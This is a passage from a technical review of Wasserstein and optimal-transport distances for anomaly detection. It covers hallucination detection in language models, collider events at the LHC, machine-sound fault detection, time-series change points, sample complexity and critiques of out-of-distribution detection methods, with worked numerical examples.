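Suppose the reference is at 0, the normal points are at −3 and +3, and the anomalies are at 1 and 2. The anomalies' centre is further from the reference (1.5 against 0), but their average squared distance, which is the squared distance to their centre plus their variance, is only 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, against 0 + 9 = 9 for the normal points. Both anomalies are closer to the reference than either normal point, so a score based on this distance rates them as more normal.

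A score can rank anomalies as more normal than normal data when the anomalies are more uniform and their centre has not moved far enough. Measuring the distance to neighbours does not necessarily prevent this. On ironic tweets, Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 43.5%, and the distance to ten normal neighbours also ranked the tweets backwards. But a Wasserstein distance between whole groups would detect the difference, because it also reflects changes in spread. In the example, W1 between the two groups is 2.5. This is a reason to test batches, provided that enough of each batch is unfamiliar.

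None of the ten further tests showed a clear reversal. Five results were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The score worked best on changes of topic, reaching 79.2% on encyclopedia entries. Flipping its sign for toxic text requires labelled examples and gives a weak detector at best.

Results on Civil Comments depend heavily on which texts serve as the normal reference. T3 reached 96.8% when the normal texts were instructions to an assistant, while Saghir's score reached 46.7% when the normal texts were non-toxic comments from the same source. The two results also come from different features and models, but only Saghir's comparison tests whether toxicity itself makes a comment unusual.

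### Does an unfamiliar input imply a false answer?

Sometimes it does lead to one. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Liu and colleagues go further and treat hallucination detection as a form of OOD detection. A language model chooses each token with a linear classifier, so they measure how far the hidden state z is from the point where another token would win:

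D(z, c) = |(w_top − w_c) · z + b_top − b_c| / ‖w_top − w_c‖

Here w and b are the weights and biases of the top-ranked token and of an alternative token c. The detector, adapted from an image method called fDBD, averages this distance over the most likely alternatives and divides it by the distance from z to the average training feature. It then averages the result over the tokens in the answer. A small value signals a possible hallucination.

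On Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was 69.2% on commonsense questions and about 76% on two sets of mathematics problems. Each result was 2 to 3 points above that of the best competing method. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions with very short answers.

The score adapted from image detection uses no training data. It measures the model's uncertainty about its next token rather than how unusual the input is, so this success does not show that wrong answers come from unfamiliar questions. Liu and colleagues replace the average training feature with a point calculated from the classifier's weights, which for this model is the origin. In a related score, using the real average from the commonsense training questions lowered the AUROC from 66.1% to 62.8%, slightly below perplexity.

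Unfamiliarity can even interfere with detecting hallucinations. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2026) found that many hallucination scores based on hidden states change substantially with the type of task. Suppose true and false answers score 1 and 2 on history questions, but 5 and 6 on mathematics. The score separates true from false answers perfectly within each subject, but its AUROC over both is only 75%, because a true mathematics answer scores higher than a false history answer. Subtracting each subject's average raises the AUROC to 100%. The paper's own normalisation raised AUROC by 34 points in tests that mixed domains.

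A model can also produce false output from familiar input. For example, the German sentences that led to hallucinated translations came from the same collection as the training data. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the angles between text embeddings cannot separate correct answers from factual errors that stay within the right conceptual frame, such as a wrong date in an otherwise accurate account.

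Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions might be poor at detecting a model's errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and a model gets 40% of those wrong but only 10% of the rest. The model is then four times as likely to get an unfamiliar question wrong, but unfamiliar questions account for only 40 of its 130 errors. Flagging every unfamiliar question would miss 69% of the errors and raise 60 false alarms, and the AUROC for detecting errors would be 62%.

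## Does the method work on data that are neither images nor text?

Some scientific and industrial data are already distributions. A particle collision spreads momentum over many directions, and a machine's hum spreads power over many frequencies. The ground cost can also have a physical unit, whereas the distance between two token positions in a sentence has little to do with what the tokens mean. The Wasserstein distance should therefore suit these data better than it suits softmax vectors or attention weights.

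### Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smash protons together and search the debris for signs of unknown particles. Anomaly detection is attractive here because nobody knows what those signs will look like. Craig, Howard and Li (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Transport for Event-Level Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider*, tested the W2 distance on simulated collisions from a public challenge. Each collision, or event, has up to 19 objects: four electrons or photons, four muons, ten jets (narrow sprays of particles) and one entry for momentum that seems missing because undetected particles carried it away. The data give each object's direction, as two coordinates, and its transverse momentum (the momentum at right angles to the beam).

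They turned events into distributions in two ways:

- The 2D version places each object at its direction and gives it a mass proportional to its transverse momentum.
- The 3D version adds transverse momentum as a third coordinate and gives each of the 19 objects a mass of 1/19. If an event has fewer objects, the unused ones sit at the origin.

The choice matters because the masses must add up to 1. Suppose one event has two objects with 20 GeV of momentum each, and another has two objects with 200 GeV each in the same directions. In the 2D version, each object has half the mass in both events, so the distance is 0. In the 3D version, two masses of 1/19 must each move 180 units, so W2 is 180 × √(2/19), or about 58. A common alternative, the Energy Mover's Distance, adds a term for the difference in total energy, but *Which Metric on the Space of Collider Events?* (2021) notes that this is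 only one of many possible extensions.

The anomaly score is the W2 distance from an event to the nearest event in a reference set of ordinary events. Craig and colleagues also tried the average distance to the set, which worked less well because ordinary events come from several very different processes. The average distance was a poor score for a single point for the same reason.

They also fed the 3D distances to two simple classifiers. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish ordinary events from altered copies with extra objects, split objects or rescaled momentum, and used a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to fit a boundary around ordinary events. The table gives AUROC in per cent for four hypothetical particles. AnomCLR+, from earlier work, combines an autoencoder with contrastive learning.

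| Detector | Neutral scalar A | Neutral scalar h⁰ | Charged scalar | Leptoquark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D distance | 65.4 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| 3D distance | 83.7 | 74.2 | 91.3 | 84.1 |
| 3D, nearest neighbours | 83.2 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 75.7 |
| 3D, one-class SVM | 76.8 | 66.2 | 81.0 | 73.9 |
| Total transverse momentum | 74.1 | 70.8 | 92.6 | 84.2 |
| Number of objects | 89.1 | 73.8 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
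| AnomCLR+ | 90.9 | 77.6 | 93.0 | 88.0 |

Changing the ground space raised the AUROC by 13 to 27 points, but counting the objects still had a slightly higher average AUROC than the 3D distance (84.6% against 83.3%). Craig and colleagues describe the 3D distance as comparable to the best simple baseline for each particle. That is too favorable for particle A, because at a threshold that catches 30% of the A events, the 3D distance wrongly flags one ordinary event in 18, while the object count wrongly flags one in 82.

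The units may explain why the 3D distance does no better than these baselines. The direction coordinates span only about 8 and 6 units, so a momentum difference of 11 GeV outweighs any difference in direction. Each extra object also forces 1/19 of the mass to move away from the origin. The distance therefore mostly reflects total momentum and the number of objects, which the baselines measure directly.

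The classifiers did worse than the plain distance, partly because the altered copies were poor stand-ins for new particles. The nearest-neighbour classifier reached 90.2% on A when it was trained on labelled examples of the real signal. The SVM gave only yes-or-no answers, so its AUROC comes from a single threshold, which probably lowers it. Craig and colleagues chose the SVM's settings on a validation set that contained all four signals, although they call it fully unsupervised.

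Whether directions add information beyond total momentum depends on the signal. In a further test, Craig and colleagues evened out total momentum between ordinary and signal events, much as Saghir matched texts by length. They then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on labelled events with the 2D distance. Its AUROC rose from 69% to about 80% on A but fell from 81% to about 61% on the charged scalar, where the directions had mostly reflected total momentum.

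### Transport as an input or a training loss

More recent collider studies use transport to support another detector. In *Optimal Transport Event Representation for Anomaly Detection*, Cai, Bhargava and Nachman (2025) compute the W2 transport plan from a uniform 10 × 10 grid to each of an event's two leading jets. They record the average destination of each grid point's mass, which gives 400 numbers per event, and reduce these to a few. They then train decision trees to distinguish a sample of ordinary events from a sample with a little signal mixed in, without labels showing which events are signal.

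Their measure of success is

significance improvement = (share of signal kept) / √(share of background kept)

For example, keeping 25% of the signal and 0.01% of the background gives a score of 0.25/√0.0001 = 25. With about 0.5% signal, standard jet measurements plus three to five transport features scored at least 25 at the best threshold. This was about 65% higher than the score for the standard measurements alone, although the abstract describes the gain as nearly twofold. When Cai and colleagues started from a much larger set of jet-shape measurements, adding transport features barely helped.

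These numbers come from an idealised test in which the background sample matches the real background perfectly. A real search has to estimate its background, and errors in that estimate could hide a signal or produce a false one.

In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the LHC's main detectors, uses the Wasserstein distance only during training. The targets are hypothetical "semivisible" jets, which contain undetectable dark-matter particles. An ordinary autoencoder trained on simulated top-quark events had an AUROC close to 50% on these jets because it had also learned to reconstruct jets unlike its training data.

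The new method turns the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

where Ω makes the total probability 1. During training, the method draws samples from p and adjusts the network to reduce W1 between these samples and the real training jets. If the network reconstructs jets well in a region with no training data, samples appear there, their mass has to travel far, and W1 rises.

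The resulting detector matched or beat an earlier version that did not use the Wasserstein distance. Detection was also best when W1 was lowest, so the researchers could decide when to stop training without using any anomalies. Training can take up to ten times as long, but scoring a new jet takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder. Each jet was described by only eight features, and the researchers suggest a sliced version of the distance for higher dimensions.

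### Listening for faults in machines

The power spectrum, which describes how a sound's power is spread over frequencies, is another natural distribution, found in industrial monitoring. If a machine's hum rises from 100 to 105 hertz, optimal transport moves all the power by 5 hertz, and if the hum rises to 1,000 hertz, it moves the power by 900 hertz. The Euclidean distance, which compares the two spectra frequency by frequency, can be the same for both changes.

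Alaoui-Belghiti, Chevallier and Monacelli (2019), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection using optimal transport for predictive maintenance*, built an early detector on this idea:

1. Average the spectra of normal recordings to get a reference.
2. Use the Sinkhorn algorithm to compute the distance from each normal spectrum to the reference.
3. Fit a log-normal distribution to these distances and use it to set a threshold.
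4. Flag a new recording if its distance exceeds the threshold.

The original industrial recordings were confidential, so the experiment used a similar 15-minute recording of a rotating machine, with the sounds of faults mixed in. Half of the 500 test clips contained a fault sound. For a high-pitched whistle at three volumes, the optimal transport detector's accuracy was 89%, 95% and 97%. The same procedure with Euclidean distance reached 63%, 75% and 85%, and a one-class SVM stayed between 70% and 72%. For a low, repeating sound like that of a failing ball bearing, the optimal transport detector reached 54%, 64% and 84%, while the other two methods stayed at 50%.

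This is a fair comparison of the two distances, but it covers only one machine with artificial faults. The F1 scores for the bearing sound are also wrong. The paper reports 0.90 at the lowest volume, where accuracy was 54%. With half the clips faulty, F1 cannot exceed about 0.69 at that accuracy. The bearing scores are nearly the same as those for the whistle, so they may be a copying error.

### Does the order of the readings matter?

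Many detectors for sensor data compare the values in one time window with those in another. For example, *Wasserstein-based identification of metastable states in time series data* (2026) measures W2 between the readings just before and just after each moment, and looks for unusually large distances. This can detect a change in the average or the spread, but not a change only in the order of the readings within a window. The means and standard deviations that Montesuma and colleagues used for the simulated chemical plant don't depend on that order either.

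Suppose a temperature sensor reads 1, 2, 3, 4 in one window and 4, 3, 2, 1 in another. The first window shows heating and the second shows cooling, but both contain the same values, so every Wasserstein distance between those values is 0. *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces* (2020) makes the same point about reversed series. The two windows also have identical power spectra, so the method for machine sounds would not distinguish them either.

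One solution is to include time in the ground cost:

d = |difference in value| + λ · |difference in time|

Here λ is the penalty for moving a reading by one time step. *A Linear Transportation L^p Distance for Pattern Recognition* (Crook, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2020) uses a family of such distances, which can handle several sensors at once and do not require the readings to add up to 1.

Another solution treats time as the position and the readings as the mass. Désy, Golledge and colleagues (2026) do this in *Wasserstein recurrence networks for multiscale time series pattern analysis* to find recurring patterns in ancient climate records, whose measurements are unevenly spaced. In each window, they shift and rescale the values to be positive and sum to 1, and rescale time to run from 0 to 1. The table shows these options applied to the heating and cooling windows.

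| What the distance compares | W1, heating against cooling |
|---|---|
| Values only | 0 |
| Values and time, λ = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Values and time, λ = 1 or more | 2 |
| Rescaled values as mass, time as position | 0.37 |

A very large λ is not always best, because it forces the distance to compare values only at the same moment. If a pulse arrives one step late, so that 0, 9, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 9, 0, the distance is 4.5 with a very large λ but only 0.5 with λ = 1. The right λ depends on whether a short delay is harmless or a fault.

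Dynamic time warping, an older method from speech recognition, also tolerates delays. It can stretch or compress time. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that it never matches readings out of order, whereas ordinary transport can. *Coupling Matrix Manifolds and Their Applications in Optimal Transport* (2019) describes one compromise, order-preserving transport, which favours matches between similar positions in the two sequences.

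### Detecting changes in sensor data

Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) compare their detector with several established baselines in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*. The detector splits a sliding window into an older and a newer half and compares the values in each, ignoring their order. It uses a sliced distance, the average of the squared W2 distances along hundreds of random directions. To adapt the alarm threshold to recent data, the method fits a gamma distribution to the distances along the individual directions and uses a high quantile of it as the threshold.

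The next table shows results on Occupancy, a sequence of room-sensor readings. The covering score measures how well the detected segments overlap the true ones, and 100% is a perfect match. KCP compares segments with a kernel, e-divisive uses Euclidean distances, and OT-CPD uses the Wasserstein distance with a fixed threshold.

| Detector | False alarms | Covering (%) | Average delay (time steps) |
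|---|---|---|---|
| e-divisive | 12 | 64 | 53 |
| KCP | 11 | 64 | 77 |
| OT-CPD | 11 | 73 | 129 |
| Jacob and colleagues' detector | 4 | 81 | 52 |

OT-CPD raised as many false alarms as KCP, so the Wasserstein distance alone was not enough to prevent them. The adaptive threshold probably accounts for much of the new detector's reduction in false alarms, although the detector also uses a sliced version of the distance. Occupancy is a single sequence, but Jacob and colleagues report at least 48% fewer false alarms on average across their datasets, which include recordings of human movement.

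They acknowledge that the detector is conservative and can miss real changes. One reason is its high threshold. For a shift in the average readings, they derive a gamma distribution whose 95% point, used as the threshold, is 3.84 times its mean, so the newest distance must be almost four times the recent level to raise an alarm. The method keeps a running total of the distances, but the total appears on both sides of the comparison and largely cancels, so small shifts hardly accumulate.

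The projections also help identify which sensors changed, so an engineer can decide which part of a machine to inspect. Directions with large distances put more weight on the changed sensors, so the method averages the weights over these directions. In a simulation with 50 features, ten of which shifted, it identified 68% of the ten for the smallest shifts and 95% for the largest. After Jacob and colleagues removed the features it had picked, KCP no longer found the change at any shift size.

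### What the successful cases share

Each machine sound and 3D collider event has a natural representation as a distribution, with a ground cost that has physical meaning. These properties help but are not sufficient. The 2D collider version also has them, but it performed poorly because giving every event the same total mass removed the total momentum, which was one of the best clues for detecting anomalies.

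The same problem can arise elsewhere. If a machine becomes louder at every frequency by the same factor, its normalised spectrum stays the same. The rescaling that Désy and colleagues use would make a sensor that reads ten times too high look normal, which suits their search for recurring shapes but not fault detection. Unless an abnormality changes how the mass is distributed, the detector needs the missing quantity as a separate input. Adding such a quantity helped Cai and colleagues with jets. At 0.63% signal, transport features reached a significance improvement of about 12 when combined with a standard shape measurement, and about 18 when combined with the jets' masses.

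## When does a Wasserstein score beat a simpler one?

Optimal transport clearly helped on machine sounds, but on softmax probabilities it often reproduced a simpler score. To improve on a simpler score, it needs both distributions to be spread out, because only one transport plan exists if either is a single point. This is why the binary version of *WOOD* reduces to the confidence baseline. The ground cost also has to reflect how different two points are, because a cost of 0 for identical points and 1 for all others gives the total variation distance.

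When a detector has only samples from a distribution, as when it compares a batch of images with the training data, it also needs enough samples to tell a real difference from chance. Attention weights avoid this problem because the weights over a sentence are the whole distribution, not a sample.

### How many samples does it take?

Let Pₙ be the distribution of n random samples from P. The distance between Pₙ and P ought to be small, but it is never exactly zero for continuous data. The textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives bounds on its average for data inside a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1:

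average W1(Pₙ, P) ≤ C √d · n^(−1/2) if d = 1

average W1(Pₙ, P) ≤ C √d · (log n / n)^(1/2) if d = 2

average W1(Pₙ, P) ≤ C √d · n^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more

Here C is a constant. Some distributions do converge this slowly, so no better rate holds in general.

| Dimensions | Samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | A little over 4 times as many |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ times as many |

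(In two dimensions the logarithm adds a little. Starting from 1,000 samples, halving the error takes about 4,900 instead of 4,000.)

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains the rate with a covering argument. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a d-dimensional distribution grows as ε to the power −d. If there are too few samples, balls of that radius around the samples leave some of the mass uncovered, and that mass has to travel at least ε to reach a sample.

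These figures assume that the data fill all d dimensions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. If image features with 768 coordinates lie on a 10-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples, not 2⁷⁶⁸ times. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) applies this result to learned embeddings and proposes estimating their intrinsic dimension to predict how quickly a sample comes to represent them.

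The error can also fall quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose the data form ten tight clusters. With a small sample, most of the error comes from misestimating each cluster's share of the data, and that part shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The error within each cluster shrinks more slowly, but it matters only once the shares are nearly right.

Detection can still work when the rate is slow, because a detector can measure the error on normal batches and set its threshold above that error. Weed and Bach also prove that the distance stays close to its average from one sample to the next, which makes such a threshold reliable. But a large error makes small shifts hard to detect. If two normal batches have the same mean and a W2 distance of 10, moving one of them by 1 raises the distance only to √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05.

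### What the cheaper versions give up

Exact transport is also slow to compute. *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (2026) reports that it takes n³ log n steps for two samples of n points in d dimensions, while the energy distance takes dn². The energy distance is the simple form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) used earlier to compare prompts with answers. The table gives rough step counts for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

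| Method | Steps | Sampling error shrinks as |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transport | 10¹³ | n^(−1/d) |
| Sinkhorn | 10¹⁰ for the costs, then 10⁸ per update | n^(−1/2) for a fixed ε |
| Sliced, 100 directions | 10⁸ | n^(−1/2) |
| Gaussian approximation | 10⁸ | n^(−1/2) |
| MMD | 10¹⁰ | n^(−1/2) |

None of this matters for two sentences of 20 tokens, where exact transport is fast enough.

Smoothing transport with the Sinkhorn algorithm makes the estimation error fall faster as samples are added, but the constant in that rate grows quickly as the smoothing parameter ε shrinks. A nearly exact plan therefore needs nearly as many samples as exact transport. A large ε avoids this, but the Sinkhorn divergence then behaves like MMD.

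Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, turn the sliced distance, an average over random directions, into a test. They pool the two samples, then repeatedly shuffle the pool, split it again and recompute the distance. The test reports a difference if the original distance exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. This controls false alarms at any sample size n, and the smallest difference the test can detect shrinks as n^(−1/2), the best possible rate for the kinds of distribution they consider.

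That rate does not depend on the dimension, but the signal weakens as the dimension grows. If the whole distribution moves by 1 in 100 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/100 of the squared shift, so the sliced W2 distance is 0.1. Max-sliced versions keep the full shift by using the direction with the largest distance. They have to search for that direction, though, and with few samples they can pick one where the samples differ only by chance.

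**Gaussian approximation.** If both distributions are Gaussian, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, W2 has a formula:

W2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

For two Gaussians on a line, the squared W2 distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For non-Gaussian data, the Gaussian formula still compares only the mean and covariance. Suppose one distribution puts half its mass at −1 and half at +1, and another puts half at 0 and a quarter at each of −1.41 and +1.41. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives 0, but the true W2 distance is 0.77.

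### What the rival scores respond to

A small example shows how the alternatives differ. A normal text has three tokens, with features −1, 0 and +1. In text A, all three features are 0, as when a model repeats one ordinary word. In text B, the features are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so each has shifted slightly, by 0.3.

| Score | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| MMD² | 0.44 | 0.20 |
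| Mahalanobis distance of the average token | 0 | 0.37 |
| Average distance to the nearest normal token | 0 | 0.30 |
| Difference in entropy from the normal text | 1.10 | 0 |

W1 ranks A as more abnormal, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores rank B as more abnormal and score A as perfectly normal. The Mahalanobis score misses A because it uses only the average, which has not moved. The nearest-neighbour score misses it because it tests whether each token in A resembles some normal token, but not whether the normal tokens at −1 and +1 have any counterpart in A. W1 detects their absence because transport has to send mass to both. If repetition is harmless and a small drift is dangerous, however, the simpler scores give the better ranking.

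MMD agrees with transport here because it also compares whole distributions. Entropy detects the repetition, but it would give B a 0 even if B's tokens had moved by 300, because it depends on how the mass is divided, not on where it lies.

For a single feature vector, the Mahalanobis distance improves on plain distance by accounting for how much normal data vary in each direction. It assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that real features violate these assumptions, and that the length of the feature vector is a strong confounder. Its remedy is to normalise the features.

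Cosine similarity ignores length from the start. For two vectors u and v scaled to length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so cosine and Euclidean distance always find the same nearest neighbours on normalised features. The nearest-neighbour detector in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance to the k-th nearest training example. Cosine similarity can also serve as the ground cost of a transport score, as it does in OTTAWA. In *CrossHallu*, it was more informative than a Wasserstein distance that lacked a meaningful ground cost.

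### What happens when only the distance changes?

Most papers change the features, the training and the score together. *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025) has one of the better controlled comparisons. It is the June 2025 version of the study that compares retrieved prompts with answers. The table averages its AUROCs over Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on four datasets. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance between any token and its nearest neighbour in the other text.

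| Distance between prompt and answer | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 65.5 |
| Average Euclidean distance | 80.3 |
| MMD | 82.3 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 82.8 |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 85.2 |

The Hausdorff distance depends on a single extreme token and does much worse than the others. Transport and MMD are only half a point apart. Training the kernel, which means learning which differences between hidden states should count, added almost 3 points to MMD but required labelled hallucinations. The comparison doesn't include a trained transport cost. The choice of features can matter far more than the choice of distance or kernel training, as the drop from selected attention heads to whole layers showed. The selection of heads depends on the distance, so the rows of the table may not all use the same heads.

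Image generation offers a second comparison. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the squared W2 distance between Gaussians fitted to the Inception network's features of real and generated images. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies MMD to features from the same network. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports both for twelve generators, some of which appear below. Lower values mean that the generated images are closer to a reference set of real photographs.

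| Images | FID | KID (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Other real photographs | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| RAR-XXL | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.37 | 0.95 |
| SelfFlow | 5.82 | 1.13 |
| BigGAN-deep | 6.90 | 3.25 |

SelfFlow is second worst of the twelve by FID but third best by KID. Over all twelve, the rank correlation between the two measures is slightly negative (−0.24), so the distance clearly matters when the differences are this fine. FID also puts RAR-XXL marginally closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs are, while KID separates the two easily. A match in mean and covariance evidently leaves room for other differences. (FID here uses the full image sets and KID uses random subsets of 1,000, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

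Neither FID nor KID necessarily measures realism accurately. Xu and colleagues replaced the features with ones from a network trained on textures, and the resulting scores agreed more closely with human ratings than FID or KID did.

In the softmax experiment by Caron and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance beat entropy by only half a point of AUROC. They also tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which scored 0.3 points below entropy. In its usual direction, this divergence equals log K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes, so it should rank the images exactly as entropy does. If they used that direction, the 0.3-point gap is an artefact, and the Wasserstein distance's half-point lead is not much larger than that gap.

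Tran and Schreuder give a more practical reason to use transport. In their experiments, the sliced test performed well in every scenario without tuning, while the power of MMD tests depended heavily on the choice of kernel. A fixed ground cost is useful when there are no labelled anomalies for tuning a kernel.

### The "wrong questions" critique

A better distance won't help if distance is the wrong thing to measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most detectors measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label.

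Their simplest demonstration uses a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of its test images correctly without learning to distinguish cats from dogs, because its training classes didn't include dogs. Dogs landed among the cats in its feature space, so the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of both normal and unfamiliar images, though no real detector would have both. Even the oracle made mistakes on difficult datasets, and they call this error irreducible. The error was still above 5% with the largest model they tested, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet.

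Features that don't separate familiar from unfamiliar images can obscure those that do. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

Confidence-based scores can also fail when a normal image fits several labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, such scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

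Even a perfect model of the training data can detect anomalies less well than a badly wrong one. In one example, normal data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and anomalies follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs by how far right they lie and reaches 92.1%. Distance from the training data is the worse score here because it treats both sides alike, while nearly all the anomalies lie to the right.

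### How much of it applies to transport?

The point about confidence applies to *WOOD* and to other scores on softmax probabilities. An image that shows both a cat and a dog gets a high score whichever distance the detector uses. Caron and colleagues argue that distances between distributions avoid this because they remove pure noise, but their derivation equates the mutual information of two variables with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions. These quantities differ, since two independent variables have no mutual information even when their distributions are far apart.

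The points about features apply to prototype-based optimal transport and similar methods. If dogs and cats have the same features, the transport cost from dogs to cats is no higher than from cats to cats. A Euclidean ground cost also gives irrelevant directions the same weight as relevant ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores fail for the same geometric reason when a classifier is trained on a single kind of image and its features vary in only a few directions. A transport cost built from the same distances would probably have the same problem.

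Li and colleagues would like detectors to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution, which transport also does not do. That probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which stays the same if the units of measurement change. A Wasserstein distance changes with the units, which is why momentum in GeV outweighed direction in the collider events.

One reply is that the oracle is a linear classifier on the features of a single layer, so another score can beat it. In the earlier example, the normal data are at −1 and +1 and the anomalies are at 0. A linear classifier has an AUROC of 50% there, while the distance to the nearest normal point separates the groups perfectly. Some of the "irreducible" error may therefore be reducible, though not in cases like the dogs, where the features almost entirely overlap.

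Another option is to compare a whole batch with the training data, which tests whether the two distributions differ, at least in feature space. This can also combine weak evidence from many images. If the scores of dogs and normal images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 53.7% for single images rises to about 82% for the average score of 100 images and 99.8% for 1,000. These gains require batches made up entirely of dogs, and the test can also flag an unusual mix of known classes, as prototype-based optimal transport can.

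The critique's language example is also less damaging than it looks. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as normal. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so high confidence is reasonable if a model handles it well. Li and colleagues themselves warn against confusing detection with generalisation, and found that training on outliers reduced a classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

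Finally, some feature distances approximate the probability that Li and colleagues want. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a distance to the training data as a whole, closely matches the log-odds that a point is normal under a particular mixture of Gaussians. The score therefore has a clear meaning if the mixture fits the features. Transport scores on single inputs have no comparable result. However, the critique's main argument doesn't apply to transport scores on machine sounds and collider events, because their features come from physical measurements rather than from a classifier that had no reason to learn what distinguishes anomalies.
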